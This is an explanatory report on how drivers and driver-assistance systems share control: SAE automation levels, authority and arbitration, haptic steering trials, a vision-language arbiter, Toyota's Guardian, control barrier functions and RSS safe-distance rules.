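# Human-AI teaming in driving: shared control, driver profiles and the limits on assistance

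## How a driver and a car can share the driving

Driver assistance covers the functions in a car that warn, brake, steer or control speed while a person remains the driver. Early versions each did one small thing, such as sounding a chime when the car left its lane. Newer cars can steer and hold their speed for long stretches while the driver watches, and a few now let the driver nudge the wheel or touch the brake without switching the assistance off. Because the driver and the software then share the controls, designers have to decide when the software should act and whose command the car follows when the two conflict. Some researchers study these choices as human-AI teaming, in which a person and an AI system work on one task and adapt to each other.

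### Who is driving at each level

Carmakers and regulators use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, to describe how a driver and a car divide the work. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. The table condenses the plain-language chart in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from PAVE, an American education campaign.

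| Level | What the feature does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives | Lane departure warning, automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Drives and supervises | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Drives when the feature requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
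| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Never has to take over | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Never has to take over | As Level 4, but everywhere |

An SAE level applies to the feature in use, so the same car may run at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 on a side street. The level also describes the role the designers intended for the person, regardless of what the person does. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. That person still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it.

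At Level 2, the driver's hands and feet may both be idle, but steering and controlling speed are only part of driving. Somebody also has to watch the road, respond to what happens on it and plan the next manoeuvre, and a Level 2 system can do this only for common situations within limits that its manufacturer sets. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN rules for approving Level 2 systems, the driver remains responsible for the vehicle at all times because the driver must handle whatever the system cannot.

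A Level 3 system must handle everything reasonably expected within its operating conditions without the driver's help. The driver may look away from the road but, as the fallback, must resume driving on request. In *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, Level 2 is "You drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available to take over.

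Liability changes at the same boundary. The manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards, according to S&P Global's industry analysis *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). The first Level 3 systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year. Mercedes is replacing its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, with a Level 2 system that reaches German buyers in late 2026, according to electrive's *New driving assistant from Mercedes available in Germany from late 2026* (2026). For the next few years, then, most buyers of advanced systems will get a great deal of help from the car but will still legally be the driver.

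In 2026 a UNECE working party sent draft amendments to Regulation 171 forward for a vote in June. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative was concerned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the system might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving.

### Warning, intervening, taking turns and steering together

The levels do not specify how driver and car divide a task from one moment to the next. A warning system, such as lane departure warning, does not divide the task, because the driver keeps every control and decides how to respond. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) requires lane departure warning to work at least between 65 and 130 km/h and to alert the driver by the time a tyre is 30 centimetres past the marking.

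An emergency intervention takes over a control, such as the brakes, for a moment and then returns it to the driver. The EU's General Safety Regulation on EUR-Lex defines advanced emergency braking as a system that detects a potential collision and slows the car to avoid or soften it. SAE does not count such functions as driving automation because a moment of braking does not change whose job it is to drive. Interventions are much rarer than warnings. BMW Group's *With the launch of the Neue Klasse* (2026) reports about 8 million collision warnings and 243,977 steering or braking interventions in one month from 1.3 million cars in Europe, or one intervention about every 6,600 km. BMW credits those interventions with helping to prevent collisions, but the count cannot establish that because nobody knows what the drivers would have done unaided.

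Under traded control, the driver and the car take turns being in charge. Level 3 systems, such as Mercedes's Drive Pilot, generally work this way. UNECE's Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping describes the activated system as "in primary control of the vehicle". Many Level 2 systems also trade control. A light press of the brake switches the assistance off, and the driver has to switch it on again. In *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020) noted that most of the advanced assistance systems of the time traded control. They said the weakness of this approach is that drivers trust the automation too much and then fail to regain control when the request comes at short notice.

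Shared control means that driver and car act on the same steering, braking or speed task at the same time. The term goes back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, and Marcano and colleagues use a stricter definition by Abbink and others. It requires driver and car to act continuously on the same specific task. Both must perceive and act, which rules out warnings, and each must be able to do the task alone under ideal conditions, which rules out anti-lock brakes. A driver who steers while cruise control manages the speed is not sharing control in this sense, because each is doing a different task.

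The BMW iX3 is probably the closest thing on sale to shared control. BMW Group says the driver can steer or brake lightly to change what the assistance does without switching it off, and Mercedes claims the same for steering in its new system. It is hard to tell from what the makers publish whether this meets Abbink's standard. According to BMW Group's *Symbiotic Drive*, the assistance adapts at once to the driver's input and takes over again afterwards. According to BMW's British site, the car accelerates back to its previous speed after the driver has braked gently. The driver and the car could be acting on one control together or taking turns very quickly.

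### Authority, and what it depends on

Once both parties act at the same time, their commands need weights. Authority is the weight that the driver's or the car's command has in what the vehicle does, and arbitration is the procedure that sets it. Marcano and colleagues express this as a weighted average. With D for the driver's command, A for the automation's, and λ for the automation's authority, the vehicle receives

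u = λA + (1 − λ)D, with λ between 0 and 1.

If the driver steers 2 degrees left, the automation steers 1 degree right, and the automation's share of control, λ, is 0.25, the combined steering angle is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1, or 1.25 degrees left. If λ is 0.75, the same inputs give 0.25 degrees right. Only a steer-by-wire car, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, can blend angles this way, and its designers can give the automation final authority. In an ordinary car, the driver and the automation both apply force to the same steering column, and a driver who pushes hard enough overrides the automation.

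An override is an action that cancels the other party's command. UNECE defines only overrides by the driver, as any use of the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering to intervene temporarily on the assistance. Cars also override drivers. A new BMW, for example, brakes if the driver stamps on the accelerator when the car is barely moving and an obstacle is less than a metre away.

Authority is also separate from responsibility. Under Regulation 171 the driver answers even for a manoeuvre that the system started.

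A sensible arbitration procedure needs information about the driver. Driver state is the driver's current condition, such as being drowsy, distracted or ready to take over. Regulation 171 requires Level 2 cars to monitor it, although UNECE concedes that the monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver is thinking about something else. A driver profile is a stored record of the driver's lasting habits, traits, preferences, needs and entitlements. Real systems combine the two. *Human - Artificial Intelligence Teaming for Automotive Applications* (Spyrou, Kappatos and Anagnostopoulou, 2024) describes a lane departure warning by Ahadi-Sarkani and Elmalaki that adjusts its timing and frequency to each driver. It uses the person's driving characteristics, which belong in a profile, and their present concentration, which is a state.

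The procedure also needs the traffic rules. A permitted action is a manoeuvre that these rules allow in the present situation. A program can identify permitted actions using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things, relations and rules from which a computer can draw conclusions. For example, if the marking ahead is a solid line and vehicles may not cross solid lines, the program can conclude that the car may not overtake across it. UNECE requires manufacturers to design the manoeuvres that a system initiates to follow national traffic rules, but a system that helps with a manoeuvre the driver chose need not ensure that it is legal.

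### What "teaming" adds to "assistance"

Most driver assistance does not meet the criteria for a human-AI team. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the criteria of O'Neill and colleagues: the person regards the AI agent as an independent entity, the agent has considerable decision-making ability of its own, and the two roles depend on each other. For full collaboration, the paper adds that both sides must adapt as the situation changes, communicate in both directions and decide jointly. Emergency braking does none of this. A lane change that the car proposes and the driver accepts with a glance in the mirror comes closer. In Auto Express' *BMW's new ADAS tech*, Peter Waldmann, BMW's vice president for automated driving, says the approach for European buyers is that the machine makes an offer and the driver says yes or no.

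In a human-AI team, one side can have much more control than the other. Spyrou and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. When the human is "in the loop", the AI reports and waits for direction. When the human is "on the loop", the AI acts unless the person overrides it. At the other end of the range, the human and the AI are peers who influence the same control with separate authority. Spyrou and colleagues also review a driving project by Gopinath and colleagues in which the person controls the vehicle throughout and the AI gives only recommendations, alerts and similar support.

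Calling a driver and a car a team does not shift responsibility away from the driver. BMW advertises cooperative steering and braking, but warns on the same page that drivers are still responsible for judging the traffic. Teaming also does not guarantee better results. Gao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others in which people and AI together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. That average covers many kinds of task and settles little about cars, but it is a poor basis for assuming that sharing the driving must help. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman distrusts the team metaphor because people who treat an AI system as a teammate may lose control over it. Gao and colleagues keep the metaphor but reserve final decisions for the human, a rule that is harder to apply when the human is falling asleep at 90 km/h than when they are working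 at a desk.

### Three questions and a tired driver

Every design for sharing control has to specify what information the car has about the driver, what the car may do, and which of them prevails when they conflict.

How much a car should intervene depends on how well it can tell what the driver intends and on whether the driver can turn the help off, as the EU's rules for emergency lane keeping show. These systems steer a car back when the driver leaves the lane unintentionally. But drivers may lawfully cross a dashed line, and the Commission considers it particularly difficult for current technology to tell whether they mean to, so at dashed lines the rules require only a warning. The Commission worried that needless corrections would prompt drivers to turn the system off. Where the manufacturer provides a switch, drivers can do this with two deliberate actions, and the system stays off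 until the car is next started.

One case shows how much designs can differ. A tired driver who habitually speeds is travelling at 90 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. The car is drifting towards the solid centre line, and a cyclist is ahead. Crossing the line is illegal but would give the cyclist room.

If the cyclist is 100 metres ahead and riding away from the car at 20 km/h, the car closes the gap in about five seconds. UNECE treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid it. Here, that happens when the gap is about 38 metres, with two seconds left.

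The drift towards the line is ambiguous, because an alert driver who meant to give the cyclist plenty of room would move the same way. The driver's state suggests that an accident is developing. The liking for speed recorded in the profile doesn't help determine whether the movement is deliberate, though it does predict that the driver will resent being slowed to 80. The car could avoid both the line and the cyclist by slowing down and staying behind, which breaks no rule, but whether it may do so unasked depends on its authority. Whether crossing the line would be safe depends on oncoming traffic, which neither the driver's state nor the profile covers.

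BMW already sells a lane keeping system that does not intervene when a turn signal, an active steering input or a shoulder check shows that the driver means to leave the lane, as long as no collision or road departure is foreseeable. On a test track in France, an iX3 prototype let a reporter from Auto Express cross the white line to pass a stranded car after a look in the mirror. A drowsy driver who drifts gives none of these signals, so on BMW's description the car would warn the driver or steer back into the lane, behind the cyclist. The evidence for how well the system detects intent is limited to BMW's own account and one drive with Waldmann in the passenger seat. Neither covers a driver who is tired, speeding and still looking straight ahead.

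## Steering together all the time

The argument for sharing control continuously starts from the fact that people supervise partial automation poorly. In his doctoral thesis, *Shared Control Strategies for Automated Vehicles*, Marcano Sandoval (2022) points out that even attentive drivers lose track of the traffic or become drowsy after a period of inactivity. He would swap the roles, so that the person drives and the automation supervises.

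Drivers who never stop steering also stay in practice. Their hands are already on the wheel when something goes wrong, and they can feel through it what the automation is about to do. If the wheel resists a left turn, the driver learns, without looking at a screen and before the car has moved far, that the automation has calculated a different path. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center and NASA compared this to riding a horse. Horse and rider feel each other's movements through the reins, and the rider can shorten the reins for direct control or loosen them to leave more to the horse.

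Experiments give the idea some support. In their 2020 review, Marcano and colleagues list studies in which torque from the automation improved lane tracking or reduced collisions with obstacles, and one in which it reduced fatigue. Some studies also found that drivers needed to look at the road less and could do other things at the wheel. Marcano and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that sharing control keeps drivers aware. Some drivers also misread the torque, worked harder against it or felt overwhelmed.

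### Adding torque and blending commands

In haptic shared control, an electric motor adds torque to a steering wheel that the driver still holds. The wheel stays mechanically linked to the tyres, so it turns according to the sum of the torques from the driver, the motor and the tyres, which tend to straighten. A motor that is too weak has no effect on what the driver does, while one that is too strong makes the driver feel pushed around.

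Designers also have to choose which path the motor pulls towards. The middle of the lane is not always a good choice, because people usually cut bends, and a system that follows the centre line will push against drivers who are doing nothing wrong.

Blended control applies the weighted average from the previous section and requires steer-by-wire. Without a mechanical link, the driver cannot feel the automation's contribution unless a second controller recreates it at the steering wheel. A haptic system does not literally average the two commands, because software cannot scale down the force in a driver's arms. In such a system, the automation's authority is how hard the motor can pull against the driver. *The Haptic Link Enabling Driver-Automation Teaming* (2024) describes a steering control that lets the driver intervene without fully deactivating the automation. Its designers believe that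 this makes steering more intuitive and builds trust.

### Tecnalia's co-pilot

Tecnalia, a Basque research centre, built one of the more complete haptic systems with Fiat's research centre and other partners. *From the Concept of Being “the Boss” to the Idea of Being “a Team”* (Marcano, Tango and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's three parts: a steering controller, a module that sets the controller's authority, and a display.

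The controller uses model predictive control. Many times a second, it uses a mathematical model of the car to predict the next 1.5 seconds and searches for the steering torque with the lowest penalty. Straying from the planned path, steering abruptly and using more torque all add to the penalty. The controller must also keep the car's rotation rate within a limit. A conventional autopilot commands a steering angle, but this controller commands a torque because a wheel that a motor holds at a set angle is harder for the driver to move.

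Raising the authority makes the wheel stiffer around the automation's preferred angle, and a stiffer wheel is more likely to oscillate. The damping ratio, which measures how well the wheel settles, is

ζ = b / (2√(J·k)),

where b is the damping, J the wheel's inertia and k its total stiffness. At the normal setting, the tyres and the automation each supply about half of k. Multiplying the automation's half by m therefore multiplies the total by (m + 1)/2, and keeping ζ constant requires √((m + 1)/2) times as much damping. For m = 7, the motor has to double it. In simulator trials, a driver held the car about 2 metres off centre and then let go. With fixed damping, higher authority made the wheel oscillate. With the adjusted damping, it stayed stable.

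The second part sets the authority, the maximum torque the motor may apply, from 0 to 15 newton metres (Nm). Drivers can barely feel 2 Nm. At 6 Nm the guidance is strong but leaves some freedom, and at 10 Nm a driver can still override it. The module sets the limit using the car's distance from the lane centre and a distraction score estimated from the driver's head position. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a reading can belong partly to two categories. For example, a car 1.2 metres off centre is mostly at a "medium" distance and partly at a "high" one. The module combines the results of the matching rules, so the torque limit changes smoothly. The table gives the main rules.

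| Driver | Small deviation | Medium deviation | Near the lane edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Manual | Low authority | Medium authority |
| Partly distracted | Low authority | Medium authority | High authority |
| Distracted | Medium authority | High authority | High authority |

The table is based on two principles. The system should help as little as possible while the driver is coping, even if the driver is looking away. But when a distracted driver does something unsafe, the system should intervene, even if that is uncomfortable or overrides the driver. A driver with a mechanically linked steering wheel therefore keeps final control only while strong enough to overpower the motor.

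The rules also cover only the driver and the lane. If the driver in the earlier cyclist example is looking ahead and deliberately swings 1.5 metres out to pass, the module would classify them as an attentive driver near the lane edge and allow roughly 6 Nm of torque back towards the cyclist.

The third part is a display that shows a picture of the surroundings next to a bar indicating how much authority the automation has. It should help drivers understand why the wheel is resisting them. In 2021 it was a prototype that did not yet receive data from the simulator, so the first experiment tested only the steering.

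### Five distracted drivers

Five people drove a simulated motorway at 85 km/h while adaptive cruise control managed the speed. Every 20 seconds, a sound cued them to press a button on a touchscreen to their right, which took their eyes off the road for two to three seconds. Each person drove for six minutes in each of four modes. Manual driving gave no steering help. Lane keeping applied up to 3 Nm of torque near the edge of the lane, and lane centring applied up to 3 Nm all the time. Shared control followed the rules above. Tecnalia's own controller produced all the assistance, so the lane keeping and lane centring were imitations of commercial systems.

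Without help, distracted drivers drifted out of the lane. Marcano and colleagues write in one place that all five did so at least once and in another that one driver never did. Lane keeping prevented every departure, although the car came within 0.76 seconds of crossing the line. Lane centring and shared control both kept the car much closer to the middle.

While drivers were attentive, shared control tracked the lane about as well as lane centring but interfered less, applying about 1 Nm of torque where lane centring could apply up to 3 Nm. Lane centring made attentive drivers work harder than they did with no assistance, because it resisted their small movements around the centre line. Lane keeping demanded the least effort, followed by shared control. Participants found lane centring the most intrusive mode and tended to give shared control the best overall marks, though one gave manual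 driving a perfect score.

These results favour a motor that adjusts its strength over one that does not. But shared control could pull much harder than lane centring during distractions, which probably explains some of its better tracking. Only five drivers took part, and all had some connection with research on automated driving.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether shared control preserves skill or awareness. Four of the five participants felt at least as obliged to watch the road under shared control as under lane centring, which is mildly encouraging. A stronger test would be to switch the assistance off without warning and measure how well people cope, which Marcano and colleagues list as future work.

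### Overtaking a truck

In *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022), Tecnalia's researchers put 13 drivers aged 23 to 64 behind a truck on a simulated two-lane road. The truck drove at 70 km/h and hid any oncoming traffic, while the drivers' cruise control was set to 90 km/h. They asked the drivers to cover as much distance as possible without an accident. Each driver used two systems for about ten minutes each, in an order that differed between two groups.

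The Level 2 system combined lane centring with adaptive cruise control. It switched off when the driver applied more than 3 Nm of torque to the wheel, and the driver pressed a button to switch it back on. The shared system inferred from the car's sideways movement whether the driver wanted to change lanes. If there was enough visibility and time to pass, it gradually released the wheel. Otherwise it steered back towards the lane, with a torque that grew with the risk of collision. It automatically resumed steering once the driver returned to the lane.

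| Measure | Level 2 | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls (0.5 to 1.5 seconds from collision) | Almost 20% of events | About 2% |
| Near misses (under 0.5 seconds) | 7 | 1 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Aborted attempts in which the car had left its lane | Almost 70% | 48% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 76.3 | 80 |
| Acceptance score, from −2 to 2 | 0.73 | 1.12 |

The reduction in close calls is large, but the comparison favoured the shared system because it could steer to avoid a head-on collision, while the Level 2 car had no steering correction for oncoming traffic. A fairer comparison would have used a car with the same emergency steering and an ordinary on-off switch. The difference in usability could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

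Much of the benefit also came from gentler changes of control rather than from continuous sharing. During a safe pass, the driver steered alone, as in traded control. The average handover to the driver took 0.67 seconds with the shared system, compared with 0.3 seconds in the Level 2 car. No driver of the shared system left the road when returning to the lane after a completed pass, while there were six such departures with Level 2. Both crashes happened after the driver had passed the truck without keeping up enough speed, which the system could not help with because it shared only the steering.

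### When the average is a collision

Suppose that a driver steers 3 degrees left to pass an obstacle while the automation steers 3 degrees right to pass it on the other side. If left is positive and each has an equal share of authority, the vehicle receives

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0 degrees

and drives straight into the obstacle. Either command alone would have avoided it. Giving the driver 75% of the authority produces 1.5 degrees left, which may still be too little.

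The safe steering angles lie in two separate ranges, with the obstacle between them, and an average of the two parties' steering angles can fall between those ranges. Shares close to 0 or 1 avoid this, but then one party is steering almost alone.

A haptic wheel has the same problem, because equal and opposite torques cancel. The driver can feel the resistance and give way, but that takes time, and some drivers in the 2020 review responded to steering assistance by increasing their own effort.

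### Choosing between intentions

Another answer is to choose a manoeuvre instead of averaging steering angles. Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFe-Copilot*, a project at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, that a path halfway between two plans may match neither party's intention. Their system therefore compares the plans in words.

Software first reduces the automation's planned path to a label such as "stop", "turn" or "drive forward". It also labels the driver's actions, rating braking from "not applied" to "maximum". These labels go to a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret images and text together (the researchers used OpenAI's o3). The model also receives information about the driver's attention and three frames from the front camera, taken half a second apart. It describes the scene, infers what the driver is probably trying to do, and selects the driver's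 plan, the automation's plan or a combination of the two.

In one example, the driver brakes hard and glances left as a fire engine approaches. The model infers that the driver most likely wants to give way, and warns that continuing at 20 mph could be risky or illegal. For the obstacle described earlier, it would choose between going left, going right and stopping. It might choose badly, but it would have no reason to steer down the middle.

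The system has two ways of involving the driver. In proactive teaming, it arbitrates whenever the driver intervenes. In supervisory shared control, it prompts the driver for input when the automation's plan looks unreliable, either because the candidate paths differ widely or because their average jumps from one camera frame to the next.

This solves the averaging problem by giving up much of what made continuous sharing attractive. Even when the model selects the driver's plan, software works out the path and steers along it. The driver indicates what they want and the car carries it out, which Abbink's definition of shared control excludes.

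Nguyen and colleagues first tested the choices with a "mock human", a simulated driver whose plans they wrote in advance. A plan counted as correct if it avoided an immediate collision and let the car finish its route. The table compares the system with a rule of always obeying the human and with a decision tree, a fixed set of if-then rules that a language model wrote.

| Intended share of correct human plans | Right choices: always obey | Right choices: decision tree | Right choices: vision-language model | Human plans the model accepted that were correct |
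|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 58.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 58.6% | 93.3% | 88.2% |
| 25% | 25% | 62.1% | 90% | 80% |

The model never rejected a correct human plan, but it accepted some wrong ones. In the last row, one in five of the human plans it accepted was wrong. However, that row's figures are possible only if 40% of the human plans were correct, instead of the stated 25%.

A test with a mock human shows very little about how the system would share control with a real driver. The mock human supplies a plan and never reacts to what happens next, whereas a real driver may hesitate, change course halfway, fight the system's decision, or stop paying attention after a few weeks of good performance. Because the researchers scripted the driver's actions, the intentions behind them were probably also easier to infer than those of a tired person. The test does show that the model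 can usually distinguish a good scripted plan from a bad one. Nguyen and colleagues leave more extensive trials with people, and any automatic check of the chosen plan, to later work. They also don't report how long the model takes to answer, which matters when the car is five seconds from a cyclist.

The researchers then showed 40 scenarios to 38 people, who had been driving 3.3 years on average. The respondents saw the same three frames as the model, with a written description, and agreed with its decision in 92% of cases. When asked to arbitrate the scenarios themselves, they said they would have proposed the same plan 76.9% of the time and found the system's plan unacceptable 5.3% of the time. The survey shows that the decisions look sensible to people at a screen, who are under no pressure and do not face the consequences.

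In a separate test of 180 simulated scenarios, asking for human input when the automation was uncertain lowered the collision rate from 46.1% to 38.9%, though the automation drove very poorly to begin with.

A designer could combine the two approaches by first settling on a manoeuvre and then using torque to guide the driver through it. Tecnalia's overtaking system did a simple version of this when it inferred that the driver wanted to pass and either released the wheel or pulled back. But it had only one lane to return to. Neither team tested a haptic wheel with a driver who wanted to pass an obstacle on the left while the automation steered to the right of it.

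## Stepping in only when a safety limit is near

A guardian design reduces conflict over the steering wheel by letting the driver steer, brake and accelerate freely. The car changes a command only when following it would take the car out of its safety envelope. The envelope is the set of states (positions, speeds and directions) from which the car can still avoid a collision or a loss of control, under stated assumptions about the road and everyone on it.

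Like continuous sharing, stepping in only near a safety limit should keep drivers in practice. The software also has an easier task than the one Nguyen and colleagues gave their vision-language model, because it doesn't have to infer the driver's intentions, only determine whether the car could still get out of danger.

Many cars already have simple systems that intervene only near a safety limit. Emergency braking acts only when a collision is close. Stability control brakes individual wheels when the car isn't turning the way the driver is steering. *Beyond Levels of Driving Automation* (Huang, Jin and Lo, 2025) assigns both functions to a "Guardian" role, in which the AI may override the driver in an emergency. Each system covers only a few safety limits, though. Stability control can stop a spin, for example, but it doesn't account for a lorry in the next lane.

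### Toyota's Guardian

Toyota presented a much broader version, called Guardian, in January 2019. Most of the time the driver should feel fully in control. The car begins to nudge the driver back near the edge of the envelope, which shifts from moment to moment. Toyota compared this to a modern fighter jet, in which the pilot moves the stick and a flight control system works out how to carry out that input while keeping the aircraft stable.

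The presentation opened with a three-car crash on Interstate 80 in California. A Toyota test car's sensors had recorded it while a person was driving with the automation off. Engineers turned the recording into a simulation, trained Guardian on it, and then restaged the crash on a test track with a soft dummy car. Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way, which shows why a guardian might need to control more than the brakes. Toyota believes the system could have prevented the original crash or made it less severe, but the restaging is weak evidence because Guardian had trained on the same event. In another demonstration, a car pulled out from behind a row of parked vehicles, too close for Guardian to avoid it by braking. Guardian warned the driver, swerved into the next lane while it was briefly clear, and swerved back.

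Guardian was also meant to monitor the driver, since a driver who has seen a danger and is about to brake needs no help. MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments* describes an early stage of the project, when cameras inside the car tracked the driver's head and gaze. Toyota was then testing only whether the software could recognise hazards and detect whether the driver had spotted them.

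A guardian like this still needs the costly sensing of a self-driving car, because it has to detect a great deal to establish that the next lane is clear. Toyota Research Institute ran Guardian on the same sensors and cameras as Chauffeur, its self-driving project. Guardian avoids the everyday judgement, which stays with the driver. One of Toyota's examples of what makes Chauffeur hard is a police officer waving a car to a stop at a green light, a situation the driver handles under Guardian.

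In 2019 Toyota said it would build Guardian and offer it to other carmakers. Six years later, researchers at its institute still considered this kind of shared control hard to move out of the laboratory. *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) points to the limited computing power in production cars and to optimisation methods that can settle on a poor answer or find none.

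### The smallest correction

Engineers call the underlying principle minimal intervention. At each instant, the car applies the command u that solves

minimise ‖u_driver − u‖², subject to the car staying in the safe set.

The system applies the safe command closest to the driver's. If the driver's command is already safe, the system leaves it unchanged. If the driver asks to accelerate at 1 m/s² when safety requires braking at 2 m/s² or more, the car brakes at 2 m/s², even though it could brake much harder.

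Making the smallest safe correction also avoids the crash in the previous section, where averaging two good steering angles sent the car into the obstacle. Suppose the car must steer at least 2 degrees left or right to clear the obstacle, and the driver steers 1 degree left. The smallest safe correction is 1 more degree to the left, so the car passes on the side the driver chose. The rule fails to determine a side only when the driver steers exactly straight, because both corrections are then equally small.

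The hard part is working out which states are safe. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, a project at Princeton and Toyota Research Institute, start from a margin g, the distance to the track edge or the nearest car, whichever is smaller. A negative margin means that the car has already left the track or hit something. But a positive margin is no guarantee. A car 5 metres from a wall at 50 km/h has a positive margin and no way of stopping in time. The researchers therefore calculate a safety value V, the smallest margin that the car would ever have if someone drove it perfectly from now on:

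V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Here x is the car's current state and f(x, u) is the state that follows from command u. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more. V is negative for the car facing the wall.

A last-resort guardian does not intervene until V reaches zero, then takes over completely with the best escape maneuver it can find. This gives the driver the most freedom but makes the takeover abrupt.

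A control barrier function allows a gentler approach. Its value is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge, and the controller limits how quickly it may fall. The limit tightens as the value nears zero, so the car never crosses the edge. Oh and colleagues use V as the barrier function and require each command to preserve at least 70% of it. A value of 10 may fall to 7, then 4.9, then 3.4, but never to zero. Their controller runs 30 times a second, so the value could still drop from 10 to below 0.3 in a third of a second, and a driver with plenty of margin hardly notices the rule.

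Barrier functions also suit cars with modest computers because, as Dallas and colleagues note, engineers can often write the problem as a quadratic program, which a computer solves quickly. Their safe set is an ellipse of states from which the car can recover without spinning, defined by the angle between where the car points and where it is travelling, and by how fast it is rotating. *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (2024), from the same institute, also includes states in which the car would spin without correction, as long as some command could still prevent it. An envelope that wide gives a skilled driver a lot of freedom, but it relies on the automation to work when the driver reaches the edge.

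The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the safety value, V. Calculating V exactly becomes unmanageable beyond about six variables, and Oh and colleagues' system used 133. They instead trained a neural network to estimate V, over three weeks and 12.8 million steps in a racing simulator, but did not prove that its estimates were right. When they let the software search all possible commands for the smallest correction, the results were not safe enough, so they restricted the search to a straight line between the driver's command and the network's best escape command.

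That fix can send the car round the opposite side of the obstacle from the one the driver chose. For example, if the driver steers 1 degree left and the network's escape command is 3 degrees right, the nearest safe command on the line between the two is 2 degrees right.

### How far behind is far enough?

For some situations, engineers can write the safety limit as a formula. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS as a set of rules meant to capture the legal duty of care. The rules were written for self-driving cars, but a guardian can use the same limits.

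The rule for following another car assumes a bad moment. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind accelerates for a short response time before its brakes come on, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B,

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, b is its braking and B is the front car's braking. Suppose both cars are doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

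| | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 12.75 m | 39.75 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 84.5 m | 98.0 m |
| Less front car's braking distance | 39.1 m | 39.1 m |
| Minimum gap | 58.2 m | 98.7 m |

One extra second of response time adds 40 metres to the limit, so the limit depends heavily on the estimate of how quickly the driver will react. But this matters only if the driver has to brake. A car that can brake by itself can use its own response time, however sleepy the driver is. A guardian could therefore keep two limits, warning a slow driver at 99 metres and braking at 58.

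The tired driver from the first section is doing 90 km/h, 100 metres behind a cyclist riding at 20 km/h. Under the same assumptions, the minimum gap is about 95 metres if the car brakes by itself, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, and 136 metres if it waits for the driver, who takes 1.5 seconds. The situation is therefore already dangerous in the second case, while in the first there are about 5 metres to spare. The car would reach UNECE's threshold for an imminent collision, about 38 metres, roughly three seconds later. That threshold is shorter because it assumes the car brakes harder and the cyclist keeps riding steadily, whereas the RSS calculation allows for a sudden stop.

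The safety limit is partly a choice. If the rear car in the table can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap for the quick response falls from 58 metres to 30. A driver who keeps two seconds behind the car in front, as many learners are taught, is 50 metres back at this speed. That driver counts as in danger if the assumed braking is 4 m/s², but safe if it is 6. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle the values, and accept that they could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry roads and ice.

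Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, under the rule's assumptions, a car that responds properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the lane using KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than B. A designer could guard against that by making B very large, but the formula would then treat every car ahead as stationary. At 90 km/h, even the quick response would need a gap of 97 metres, and traffic would hardly flow.

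### A test with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues compared the two kinds of guardian in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Their 83 participants, recruited at and around a university, drove a BMW round Silverstone against a slower Mazda. Most could drive but had never raced. Everyone drove unaided for five minutes, then for ten minutes with the last-resort guardian (29 people), the gradual one (29) or no help (25), and then unaided for another five. Participants knew only that an AI might assist.

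People with the gradual guardian left the track significantly less often than people without help, and felt about as much in control. They felt more in control than people with the last-resort guardian, and were more satisfied than either other group.

Early intervention didn't annoy drivers in this study. The gradual guardian was active for 30.3% of the session and the last-resort one for 19.7%, but the gradual one changed the driver's commands by about 40% less on average. Drivers seem to mind one big surprise more than many small corrections. However, they were on a simulated racetrack, where everyone is near the limit and expects to be. A commuter who felt the car correcting them for a third of the way to work might well want to turn the system off. The simulator also didn't move, so nobody felt the jolts.

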